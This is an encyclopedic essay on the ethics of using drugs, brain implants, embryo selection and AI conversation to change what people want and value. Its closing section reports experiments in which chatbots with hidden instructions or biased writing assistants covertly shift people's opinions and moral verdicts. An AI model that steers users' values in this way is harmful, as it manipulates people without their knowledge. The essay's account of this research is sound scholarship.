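# The ethics of using technology to change what people want and value

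## What desires, preferences and values are, and how they can be changed

The ethics of changing what people want is a branch of applied philosophy concerned with when someone may alter a person's desires or values by technical means, and how such changes affect everyone else. These means include drugs, brain implants, the genetic selection of embryos and conversation with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Parents, priests and advertisers have long tried to change what people want. Some of the newer methods are unusual because they bypass a person's thinking altogether, and genetic selection determines who comes to exist.

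Suppose a clinic offered a safe, hypothetical treatment that removed sexual jealousy for life. Treated people would still love, feel desire and remember their promises, but they would no longer feel hurt at the thought of their partner with someone else, or feel the urge to prevent it. Some couples would welcome the treatment because they have lost sleep, friends and perhaps an earlier marriage to jealousy. Others would be appalled. They have promised to belong only to each other, and they think a spouse who cannot mind being betrayed has abandoned that kind of marriage, even if neither partner is ever unfaithful.

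### Desire, preference, motivation and value

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a state that disposes a person to bring something about, and a better version says that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, the theory would imply that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. A person can also have a desire without acting on it. A jealous husband, for example, can want to read his wife's messages for years without ever touching her phone.

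The theory has trouble with wants that no action could serve. A man may wish that his wife had had no lovers before him, and there is nothing he can do about that. Defenders of the action theory tend to call such states wishes and leave them outside. Rival theorists start somewhere else: some hold that to desire a thing is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, others that it is for the thing to seem good. The rivalry has a practical side. Imagine a botched version of the treatment, which ends the husband's urge to check the phone and leaves him just as miserable. On the action theory it has removed his desire; on the pleasure theory it has barely touched it. (The pull and the pleasure can separate in the brain too: the same encyclopedia entry reports that rats deprived of their dopamine reward system still enjoy tastes.)

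A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a "subjective comparative evaluation", which means that it always belongs to somebody and involves at least two things. The husband desires both to look and to be a trusting man, and he may prefer not to look. Preferences can also have gaps. Someone may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and further thought may not settle it. Many couples would probably be just as unable to say whether they prefer having the treatment to going without it.

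Motivation is whatever moves a person to act, whether or not they endorse it. If the husband picks up the phone, jealousy was his motivation, however much he despises himself for it.

A value is what a person holds to be worth caring about and uses to judge their own desires and choices. Values are the hardest of the four to pin down, and people who build AI systems have often recorded preferences instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a bare ranking leaves out most of what matters. The jealousy case supports their objection. Two wives might both rank "no treatment" above "treatment", one because she regards her marriage vow as sacred and the other because she distrusts clinics. Their rankings are identical, but a convincing safety trial would change only the second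 woman's mind.

Those who welcome the treatment will say that it removes only a desire and that fidelity survives, because a treated spouse can still think exclusivity worth caring about and keep to it without the pangs. The appalled couples will answer that caring about something includes being open to hurt when it is lost, so the treatment removes a value as well. On the definition above, the first group seems right about the day after treatment, since the spouse can still judge their conduct by the old standard. Whether that standard would last ten years without the feeling that supported it is an empirical question, and there is no evidence to settle it because the treatment is imaginary.

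### Wanting to want something else

People also have views about their own desires. In a 1971 essay, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this to explain what a person is, and teaching notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a particular first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire actually move one to act. Frankfurt needed this narrower term because someone can want to feel a craving without wanting to act on it. His example is a doctor who wants to know what his addicted patients go through but has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt called creatures without second-order volitions wantons. They include animals and small children, and they can still be clever about getting what they want.

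Frankfurt's distinction between kinds of addict also applies to jealousy. One woman hates her jealousy but is still moved by it, like his unwilling addict, who takes the drug against his own will. A second thinks her jealousy is entirely proper and would be sorry to lose it, like his willing addict. A third has never thought about hers. The same treatment to remove jealousy would give the first woman the will she wants, but take from the second a motive she endorses. For the third, it would neither satisfy nor frustrate any higher-order desire.

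For Frankfurt, a person exercises freedom of the will by securing this fit between what moves them and what they want to be moved by. Changing either one can produce the fit. A different pill could leave the first woman as jealous as ever but remove her objection to the jealousy, and she too would then have the will she wants. The Pomona notes raise the general worry about whether it matters how the conformity came about. It plainly does to most people who hear about the second pill, and tests of legitimate value change are attempts to explain why.

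A second-order desire is not always the one to trust. Suppose a woman brought up to be ashamed of jealousy wishes she felt none, but her husband is in fact deceiving her. The jealousy she wants to lose is an accurate response to her situation. A second-order desire is also not the same as a value, since someone can want to lose their jealousy simply to sleep better.

Frankfurt (2005) later pointed out that people can also be harmed by their capacity to approve or disapprove of what they find in themselves. It lets them want to stay as they are or to be different, and this inner division spoils their spontaneity and makes them vulnerable to psychological disorders. The jealous woman who hates her jealousy is troubled by both the jealousy and her hatred of it, while a wanton would be troubled only by the jealousy.

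### Four routes

Someone could try to reduce jealousy in the world in four ways: by giving people reasons or information, changing their surroundings, acting directly on their brains, or selecting which people come to exist.

Information can change a person's preferences without changing their values. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simple model of this in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences sets out. An option's desirability is the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable the person thinks they are. When the person accepts a new proposition A, the new desirability of an option X is the old desirability of X and A together. In an invented example, a wife rates a lasting marriage at 10 and a broken one at 0. She thinks her marriage has a 60 per cent chance of lasting if she takes the treatment and 80 per cent if she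 doesn't, so the treatment scores 6, refusal scores 8, and she refuses. Then she learns that nine in ten treated couples stay together. The treatment now scores 9 and refusal still scores 8, so she prefers the treatment, although she still rates the two outcomes at 10 and 0.

Reasons can also change what she values. An argument might persuade her that a lasting marriage matters less than an honest one, which would change the 10 itself. Some authors doubt that this kind of change ever happens. They hold that underlying preferences stay fixed and only beliefs about how to satisfy them change. They can always explain a visible change this way by positing a constant want behind it, such as a want for pleasure, but that kind of explanation would fit any behaviour at all. It also gets ordinary experience wrong, since adults who no longer care for the games they loved at seven have not just corrected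 a false belief about the games.

The second way to change what people want is through their surroundings, and this includes most of the influence that parents and neighbours have. Social scientists have explained changes in preference by imitation, parental influence and habit. People also change their own surroundings to curb an appetite. A couple who want to be less jealous, for example, might stop sharing their phones' locations, or move to a town where people don't think an affair matters much.

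The clinic uses the third route. Ordinary bodily changes suggest how it could work. Sexual behaviour varies with hormone levels and eating with blood sugar, although people can often resist both influences. All four routes involve the brain, but on this one the change can take hold without the person noticing, understanding or agreeing with anything. In Jeffrey's terms, the treatment changes the numbers attached to outcomes without adding any new belief. The routes are not sharply separated, since an AI system that talks with someone every day both gives them reasons and is part of their surroundings.

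On the fourth route, would-be parents choose among embryos and pick the one least prone to jealousy, supposing that anyone could predict such a thing. Here nobody loses any jealousy. The child they choose never had more of it, and the more jealous child they might have had does not exist. The first three routes alter a person, so that there is someone with earlier wants, whom one could have asked, and who can compare before with after. Selection alters nobody. It changes the make-up of the next generation, one birth at a time, and an objection that rests on overriding a person's existing values has nothing to get hold of. (Editing the genes of an embryo that the parents mean to keep either way falls awkwardly between the two.)

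### Traditional values

The appalled couples are defending a traditional value. Traditional values are values that a community has inherited and holds partly because they are inherited, for example about family, sex, religion or death. A couple may have many other reasons for exclusivity, but it also matters to them that their grandparents lived by it and that they would be letting something go if they stopped. Calling a value traditional implies neither praise nor blame, since such values can be wise or cruel.

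Technology can undermine traditional values, but it can also help people keep them. Reliable contraception loosened the tie between sex and childbearing that many older rules about marriage depended on. But printing put scripture into ordinary households, phone apps now calculate prayer times for Muslims wherever they travel, and carrier screening for Tay-Sachs disease has helped strictly Orthodox Jewish communities keep arranged matches while avoiding a fatal illness in the children. People who hold traditional values also disagree about which technologies to accept. The Catholic Church rejects in vitro fertilisation, while many Orthodox rabbis permit it for married couples. Many Amish congregations forbid members to own a car but allow them to ride in one.

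They would also disagree about the jealousy treatment, though both sides would be acting out of loyalty to the traditions they inherited. In a community that has long practiced polygamy, jealousy between wives is an old problem, and a family might take the treatment in order to live as their ancestors did. A couple whose tradition is lifelong monogamy could see the treatment as the end of that tradition.

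### Berlin's pluralism

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1909–97) thought that people can disagree like this even when neither side is confused and there is something to be right about. He opposed a view he called monism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* breaks into three beliefs, all of which he thought false: that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. He held instead that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. This view is called value pluralism. Mercy can clash with justice, for example, or spontaneity with dependability, without anyone having misunderstood either value. There is no common measure for weighing them, and no rule that one always comes first.

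Relativism is the view that values are true only for a group. Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, denied holding it. He thought it was false to treat kindness and concentration camps as matters of taste, like taking coffee with or without milk. He thought that there are many human values but a finite number of them ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"), and that they are objective because pursuing them is part of being human. Someone with enough imagination can therefore understand a value they do not share, but may still have to fight it.

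Pluralism is also different from disagreement. Two people who quarrel over whether treated parents neglect their children disagree about evidence, and one of them is wrong. A monist can accept that people disagree about everything and attribute all of it to error. A conflict of values can also arise within one person. A wife can see the worth of both exclusive devotion and an easy, unpossessive love, and find that she can't have both in full.

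Critics have long complained that Berlin's position collapses into relativism, and he gave them some grounds by calling values both human creations and objective without making clear how they could be both. His better answer rests on human nature. On this account, liberty is a genuine value for everyone because of how human beings are made and, as far as anyone knows, will continue to be made. Whether human nature will stay the same makes no difference in most discussions, but it matters here because a technology that changed what human beings can care about would change the basis of these values.

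Berlin also argued that we could end the conflicts between values for good only by transforming the values themselves, which amounts to abandoning them. The couples who are appalled by a cure for jealousy say something very close to this. The couples who want the treatment can reply that they are giving up a feeling rather than a value, and that devotion and freedom will be easier to combine without it.

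Three questions must be kept separate from here on. The first is which desires and values drugs, implants, genetic selection and conversation with AI can really shift, by how much, and for how long. The second is who is harmed, the person altered or people like the appalled couples, who refuse the treatment and then have to live among those who took it. The third is whose values an AI system should serve. Alignment, which is making such a system act on the values or intentions it is meant to serve, has mostly meant satisfying people's preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, it is unclear what that means once a person's preferences change, and it is even less clear if the system itself can change them.

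## What drugs, implants and genetic selection do to human wants

Doctors have been changing what people want for decades, often by accident, though no clinic can remove jealousy. Many of the best-documented changes involve dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others and that plays a role when an animal learns to want something.

### How a cue comes to pull

Suppose a rat hears a tone and then gets a drop of sugar water. At first the rat doesn't associate the tone with sugar. When the sugar arrives, neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, release a burst of dopamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region further forward that helps turn motivation into action. The size of the burst depends on the difference between the reward the rat gets and the reward it expected.

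Neuroscientists model the learning with a rule in which each pairing raises the tone's value by a fixed fraction of the gap between it and the sugar's value. If the sugar is worth 10 and the fraction is a fifth, the tone is worth 2 after one pairing, 3.6 after two and nearly 10 after twenty. By then the rat expects the sugar, so the sugar brings no burst. The burst comes at the tone instead, because the rat can't predict when it will sound.

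Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, argues that dopamine affects attraction as well as learning. On his account, when a tone predicts a reward, the dopamine released at the tone makes the tone itself attractive, so the animal notices it and is drawn to it. He calls this pull "wanting", or incentive salience. Rats will nibble a metal lever that predicts sugar as if it were food. Hunger, stress or intoxication can strengthen the pull immediately, without the animal learning anything new about the reward.

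Liking is the pleasure an animal gets from a reward when it receives it. Researchers judge it in rats from facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Liking depends on small "hotspots" in the brain where opioids and the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals increase pleasure, and much less on dopamine. So a treatment that acts on dopamine can make an animal chase something more without enjoying it more.

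Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, separated wanting from liking about as far as anyone has. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into neurons of rats' central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and appetite, so that a laser could activate those neurons through an implanted fibre. Control rats received a virus that did not make the neurons respond to light. In one test, rats could poke their noses into one hole for sugar or another for cocaine. When the laser was paired with one of the two, rats with the light-sensitive protein chose that one 87 per cent of the time by the fourth day, whether it was sugar or cocaine. Control rats chose the two about equally often.

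Other rats encountered a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire, and the laser came on whenever they got within two centimetres of it. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept away, and most of them pushed bedding towards it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats kept going back. They took an average of five shocks each on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and about two thirds of them chewed the rod. They climbed over a barrier to reach it and even worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

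The rats don't seem to have enjoyed the shocks. They flinched at each one just as the control rats did, and some briefly held back a paw as if to avoid the next. The laser itself wasn't much of a reward either, since only 7 of 29 rats would work for it alone. Warlow and colleagues allow that it may have numbed the mouth a little in a few animals, but doubt that this explains the attraction.

The experimenters could therefore choose what a rat would pursue, which sounds like a very general power. But the laser created no attraction to an unelectrified dummy rod or a block of wood, so the target apparently had to matter to the animal already, for good or ill. The attraction also faded fast. When the researchers left the laser off, seven of eight rats cut their approaches to less than half, and the group began to bury the rod. (In a 2025 follow-up, *Wanting what hurts*, stimulating only the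 amygdala neurons with one type of dopamine receptor was enough to produce the same behaviour.)

### Drugs that turn appetites up and down

A common treatment for Parkinson's disease can change what patients want. The disease kills neurons that make dopamine, and drugs called dopamine agonists ease movement by imitating the missing chemical. They also act on the brain's reward system, and some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex in ways they can't control.

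In the DOMINION study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients at clinics in the United States and Canada, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found that 17.1 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse control disorder, against 6.9 per cent of those who were not. The study assessed patients at only one point in time, so it can't show that the drugs caused the disorders. A five-year study of French patients by Corvol and colleagues (2018) gives better evidence of cause, because it found that the disorders gradually cleared up after people stopped taking the drug.

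Many of these patients are horrified by their own behaviour, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The wants that grew were predictable: a few strong appetites with plenty of cues to trigger them. About five in six patients on an agonist had no such disorder, so a drug that transforms one person's wants can have little effect on another's.

Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, reduces appetite. It imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that also acts in the brain, and some people taking it for their weight noticed they had lost interest in alcohol. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested this on 48 problem drinkers who were not trying to cut down. Half got low weekly doses for nine weeks and half got a placebo. Craving fell more in the semaglutide group than in the placebo group. People on semaglutide also drank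 less on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days, and their average intake across all days did not fall significantly more than the placebo group's.

A larger trial has since given a clearer result. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, enrolled 108 people with obesity who wanted help, and gave everyone talking therapy alongside 26 weeks of either semaglutide or placebo. Heavy drinking fell from about 17 days in 30 to roughly 5 on semaglutide and 9 on placebo. (The drop looks smaller in the US National Institutes of Health press release, *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), which mislabels percentage points as per cent.) Craving, on a 30-point scale, fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on placebo. On both measures, the placebo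 group improved more than half as much as the semaglutide group.

Craving was self-reported, and many participants could probably guess which treatment they were getting, because 57 per cent felt sick on semaglutide and 7 per cent on placebo. Five people in the placebo group dropped out because they had been prescribed semaglutide. But a blood marker of drinking also fell in the semaglutide group and stayed flat in the placebo group, so the groups differed in more than what people reported.

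A third trial, led by Joseph Schacht at the University of Colorado, is harder to read. Fifty people took a semaglutide pill or a placebo for eight weeks, and in the main test they held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes and then rated their craving. Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) reports no significant difference between the groups on that test, though craving in daily life did fall more on the drug. Psychiatric News also reports that people drank less per day, whereas Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, write that this particular difference was not significant. (Kelley (2026), in *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*, writing for the university, gives the failed main test half a sentence.)

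Schacht's team questions whether a single rating is a good measure of craving, which might explain why the drug reduced craving at home but not in front of an actual drink. The drug may also work partly by other means, and Singh and Das list nausea, feeling full sooner and weight loss as candidates. Some evidence suggests a direct effect on alcohol's appeal. In a trial of exenatide, an older drug of the same class, the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, responded less to alcohol cues than on placebo. But the review *Do GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Alter Brain Responses to Reward-Related Cues?* reports that heavy drinking days did not fall significantly in the group as a whole. Singh and Das point out that no randomised trial has shown that any of these benefits last once people stop taking the drug.

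If GLP-1 drugs weaken wanting in general, they should weaken other desires too, but the evidence for this is thin. Hendershot and colleagues found that cigarette use fell more on semaglutide, but only 13 participants smoked. Klausen and colleagues found no effect among 31 smokers. In Schacht's trial, people on the drug used cannabis on fewer days, but only 11 participants used cannabis at the start, according to the medical news service epocrates.

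Some users describe a broader emotional flattening, with less pleasure, less interest in hobbies and less sexual desire (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Daily Herald reports that the obesity doctor Spencer Nadolsky heard about lost motivation often enough to stop thinking it a coincidence, though he says most cases resolve on a lower dose. These are anecdotes, and among so many users, some would have felt flat anyway. The trials offer weak evidence against a general flattening. Klausen's participants rated their psychological health slightly better on the drug, and Hendershot's showed no change in depression scores. But neither trial was designed to measure interest in hobbies or sex, and a question about depression could easily miss someone who feels content but has lost interest in a hobby.

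### Electrodes, ultrasound and brain interfaces

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch man, Mr B., who had lived with obsessions and compulsions for 46 years. Stimulation of his nucleus accumbens, later combined with therapy, reduced his symptoms from extremely severe to mild. He became calm and assertive and started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

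Mr B. had never cared much about music. His tastes had stayed the same for decades, and he liked the Rolling Stones best. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Johnny Cash and never tired of him. He bought all the CDs and DVDs, and walked up and down the room feeling like the hero of a film. But when the stimulator ran down, he ignored Cash without noticing and played his old favourites again.

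That on-and-off pattern is the best reason to think the current was responsible, and Mantione and colleagues take it as a sign of a direct causal link. They think Cash was not simply a new obsession, because the man enjoyed the music and felt no distress when he couldn't listen. They also suggest that Cash may have suited the confident person he had become, in which case the electrode changed his taste only by changing his mood. Nobody can settle which explanation is right from one patient who was never tested without knowing whether the stimulator was on. His doctors had not been trying to change his taste in music, and he might have come to like something else if a different song had been on the radio that day.

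Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) reported a much harder case, also from the Netherlands. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating the disease. With the stimulator on, he could move, but he was manic, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. Drugs for mania did not help. With the stimulator off, his judgement returned, but he was bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital rather than live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a body that barely worked.

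Other side effects have been welcome. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a woman with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who stopped smoking and lost a good deal of weight after stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, though it was unclear whether the stimulation caused either change. Some researchers have since deliberately targeted appetite. Shivacharan and colleagues (2022) gave two people with severe binge eating an implant that delivers an electrical pulse when it detects a pattern of accumbens activity associated with craving. Both lost control over their eating less often in the following six months.

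Focused ultrasound may eventually do some of this without surgery. Doctors already use intense beams to destroy a small spot of brain tissue in people with tremor. Weaker beams can alter how neurons fire without killing them. Rezai and colleagues (2025) aimed such a beam at the accumbens of eight people with severe opioid addiction. Their craving fell sharply and mostly stayed low over three months. The study had no sham treatment for comparison, and being treated with an impressive machine may well lead people to report less craving.

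Most brain–computer interfaces in the news record brain activity, and recording it doesn't change what anybody wants. Neuralink's implant, for example, reads signals from the motor cortex so that paralysed people can move a cursor by intending to. But the engineering that lets a device record from more neurons could later be used in devices that stimulate them.

### Genes and the choice of embryos

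Genes influence how people feel about each other. Walum and colleagues (2013) compared Swedish twins and attributed roughly a third of the variation in sexual jealousy to genetic differences. This does not show that there is a single gene for jealousy.

Researchers spent years looking for genes of that kind, with discouraging results. They would pick a gene with a plausible role in the brain, compare a few hundred people with different versions of it, and report a link to depression, aggression or marital trouble. Small samples produce many false links, and journals preferred to publish positive results. When Border and colleagues (2019) tested the 18 most-studied genes for depression in samples of up to several hundred thousand people, those genes were no more strongly linked to depression than genes picked at random.

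A single gene can strongly affect behaviour in some animals. Lim and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add a receptor for the hormone vasopressin to one part of the brain in male meadow voles, a promiscuous species, and the males came to prefer a familiar partner. But when Berendzen and colleagues (2023) bred prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, without the receptor for oxytocin, the voles still paired up. Decades of drug experiments had made that receptor look essential to pairing. Brains seem to have more than one way of forming an attachment, so a gene can affect a behaviour without being necessary for it. Rare mutations can strongly affect human behaviour too. One that disables the MAOA gene is associated with impulsive violence in the few families that carry it. Such mutations usually cause other harm as well, which is one reason they stay rare.

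A disposition like empathy is influenced by a very large number of common genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, because it draws on attention, memory, emotion and much else, and thousands of genes help to build the brain systems involved. Warrier and colleagues (2018) scanned the DNA of nearly 47,000 customers of the testing company 23andMe who had filled in an empathy questionnaire. Common variants together accounted for about 11 per cent of the differences in their answers.

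A laboratory uses such findings to compute a polygenic score for each embryo. It multiplies the number of copies of each variant the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) by the variant's estimated effect, then adds the results. The estimates usually come from comparing unrelated people, which distorts them because parents who pass on a variant also raise the child, and groups with different ancestry live in different conditions. The embryos parents choose from are siblings, so these differences in upbringing and conditions mostly cancel out among them.

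Howe and colleagues (2022) compared about 178,000 siblings and found that estimated genetic effects shrank for education, cognitive ability, depressive symptoms and smoking, among other traits. In a study of three million people, Okbay and colleagues (2022) found that only a little over half of the apparent effect of a genetic score for education came directly from the child's own genes. Such overestimates of direct genetic effects are larger for behaviour than for most bodily traits and diseases.

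The likely gain from selection is easy to estimate. Take five usable embryos and pick the one with the top score:

expected gain = 1.16 × 0.71 × r

The gain, in standard deviations of the trait, is 1.16 × 0.71 × r. The 1.16 is how far the highest of five random draws sits above the average, the 0.71 adjusts for siblings' scores varying less than those of unrelated people, and r is the correlation between score and trait. If an empathy score captured all of Warrier's 11 per cent of the variation, and predicted empathy equally well among siblings, r would be 0.33 and the gain 0.27. That would move an average child to about the 61st percentile of answers to a questionnaire. A score that captured 1 per cent of the variation would move the child to the 53rd percentile.

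Some American companies have sold embryo scores for IQ since 2025, and the same calculation applies to them with a larger r. Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten raises the expected best score only from 1.16 to 1.54 standard deviations above the average. Selection is also limited to the variants the two parents carry. Editing an embryo's DNA at many places would avoid that limit, but it would require knowing which variants cause the trait, and nobody knows that for empathy or jealousy.

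### Appetites, values and a forecast

Technology can change the strength of an appetite. The Parkinson's drugs can strengthen appetites and semaglutide can weaken them, and the evidence for semaglutide includes randomised trials in people. The typical effect is moderate and varies a lot from person to person. Where researchers have followed up, the effect tends to fade after the drug or electrical stimulation stops. They don't yet know whether this is true of semaglutide's effect on the desire for alcohol.

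Nobody has shown that technology can install a specific value. Mr B. is the nearest example, since he came to love Johnny Cash's music and rearranged his evenings around it. But nobody chose the singer for him, and loving a singer falls short of having a value by which to judge one's own conduct. Psychedelic drugs may come closer to this kind of change with beliefs. Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after psychedelic retreats and found that many moved away from the view that the world is purely physical, and that much of the shift remained six months later. However, the conversations and expectations that come with a retreat may have contributed to the shift, and the drug did not determine which doctrine people adopted.

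Values should be harder to change than wants because they depend on more than feelings. A woman who regards her marriage vow as sacred has memories of making it, beliefs about God or her husband, friends who would be shocked if she broke it, and feelings that support all this. A drug might weaken the feelings, but it is hard to imagine one that would change the rest unless someone also talked to her, which chatbots can do.

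Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, expects that technology will become able to alter human wants dramatically, at most a few decades after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expects the methods to include persuasive media tailored to each individual, drugs that weaken any human drive as Ozempic weakens appetite, drugs that strengthen those drives, genetic engineering, machines connected to the brain, and methods nobody has thought of yet.

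His main reason is that superintelligent systems would greatly speed up biology and drug design. He also expects that people who understood an artificial neural network well enough to align it would be well on the way to understanding the brain. He notes that one small group of neurons in a person's brain represents the Golden Gate Bridge and another represents Jennifer Aniston, and he supposes that a little rewiring could make that person a fan of either.

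The claim that technology could change human drives is believable. Drug companies found semaglutide without the help of a superintelligence, and there is no obvious reason why hunger should be the only drive that a drug can change through a hormone. The claim about fandom is less convincing. Neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston's face help a person recognise her, but admiring her takes much more. Nobody can read and alter every neuron in a living brain, as engineers can with the units of an artificial network.

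Human trials are also slow. Klausen and colleagues enrolled their first patient in June 2023 and published in May 2026, and better drug design would not have shortened the 26 weeks each person spent in treatment. Dearnaley's forecast of a few decades could still be right. It would look much stronger if researchers chose a target in advance, used stimulation to make a person care about it, and found that the person still cared after the current was switched off.

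## What conversation with AI does to human values

A chatbot, unlike a drug, can give people reasons. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments in which AI systems talk with people or help them write. Some researchers have concluded that people's values changed, but they usually measured something narrower than values.

Suppose a wife tells a chatbot that her husband had dinner with a former girlfriend and didn't mention it. The conversation could change a belief, if she comes to think the dinner was innocent. It could change a verdict, meaning her judgement of one case, if she decides that his silence was only a small wrong. It could change a priority, meaning the weight she gives one value against another in deciding what to do, so that peace at home counts for more than honesty that evening. Or it could change a lasting value, so that years later she no longer thinks exclusivity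 is worth caring about.

Any of these can change without the others. To show that a lasting value had changed, researchers would have to find the change across many different cases and again months later. Ideally, they would also see it in people's behavior.

### Beliefs and political opinions

AI systems can cause lasting changes in people's beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

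Political opinions mix beliefs with values. Someone can oppose a policy because they think it will fail or because they think it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders on ten questions of British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

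AI systems moved people's opinions about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people, 7.2 for the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success.

The debaters then practised with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. They matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 50 words per reply at human typing speed. Without those limits, the AI sent nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly.

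So the advantage seems to come from supplying more information than a person can type, which points to a change in beliefs rather than values. (The information need not be true. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg's group, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.)

An AI system can also shift opinions without arguing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that was biased for or against social media. These participants were twice as likely as people writing without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

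Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested how biased AI writing suggestions affected the opinions of 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. The suggestions had more effect when they appeared during writing than when people read them as plain text.

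*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on 19 interviews and the records of 1,291 writing sessions, found that people often read an AI suggestion before they had worked out what they thought, and then built on it. This could explain how someone's opinion of the death penalty changes without any new facts. But that is an opinion on one issue, and a survey straight after the writing task can't show whether the writer's idea of justice has changed.

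### Verdicts on single cases

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight cases of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same case again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the case, with hidden instructions to shift the rating. In the four control rounds, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight cases again.

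When the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and when it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness. (At exactly 5, the direction was random.) On the cases where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Only 26 people who had cases where it argued for strictness returned for the follow-up. Their ratings on those cases rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings in the control rounds stayed near 5.5.

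But the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where many of them would have drifted anyway. Suppose a student would normally give the manager a 6, but gives an 8 one morning after being annoyed by his own boss. Two weeks later the student will probably give something closer to 6, whether or not anyone has talked to him about it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group of ratings that researchers select for being high or low.

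The steady control average doesn't rule this out, because it combines high ratings that may have drifted down with low ones that may have drifted up. The paper's main measure of persuasion has a similar flaw. If a rating fell from 8 to 7 after a persuasive chat, Teng and colleagues scored the change as a gain of 12.5 per cent, because the rating had moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. They scored the same fall in a control round as a loss of 12.5 per cent. Drift towards the middle therefore counted as success for the persuasive chatbot but partly cancelled out in the controls.

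Teng and colleagues partly address this in a supplement by splitting the control cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Straight after the chat, the persuaded ratings had moved significantly more than matching controls in both directions, although the result for leniency was borderline (p = 0.045). The immediate effect therefore remains. The controls had little chance to drift, since people who have just spent five minutes talking about cats can probably remember the number they gave.

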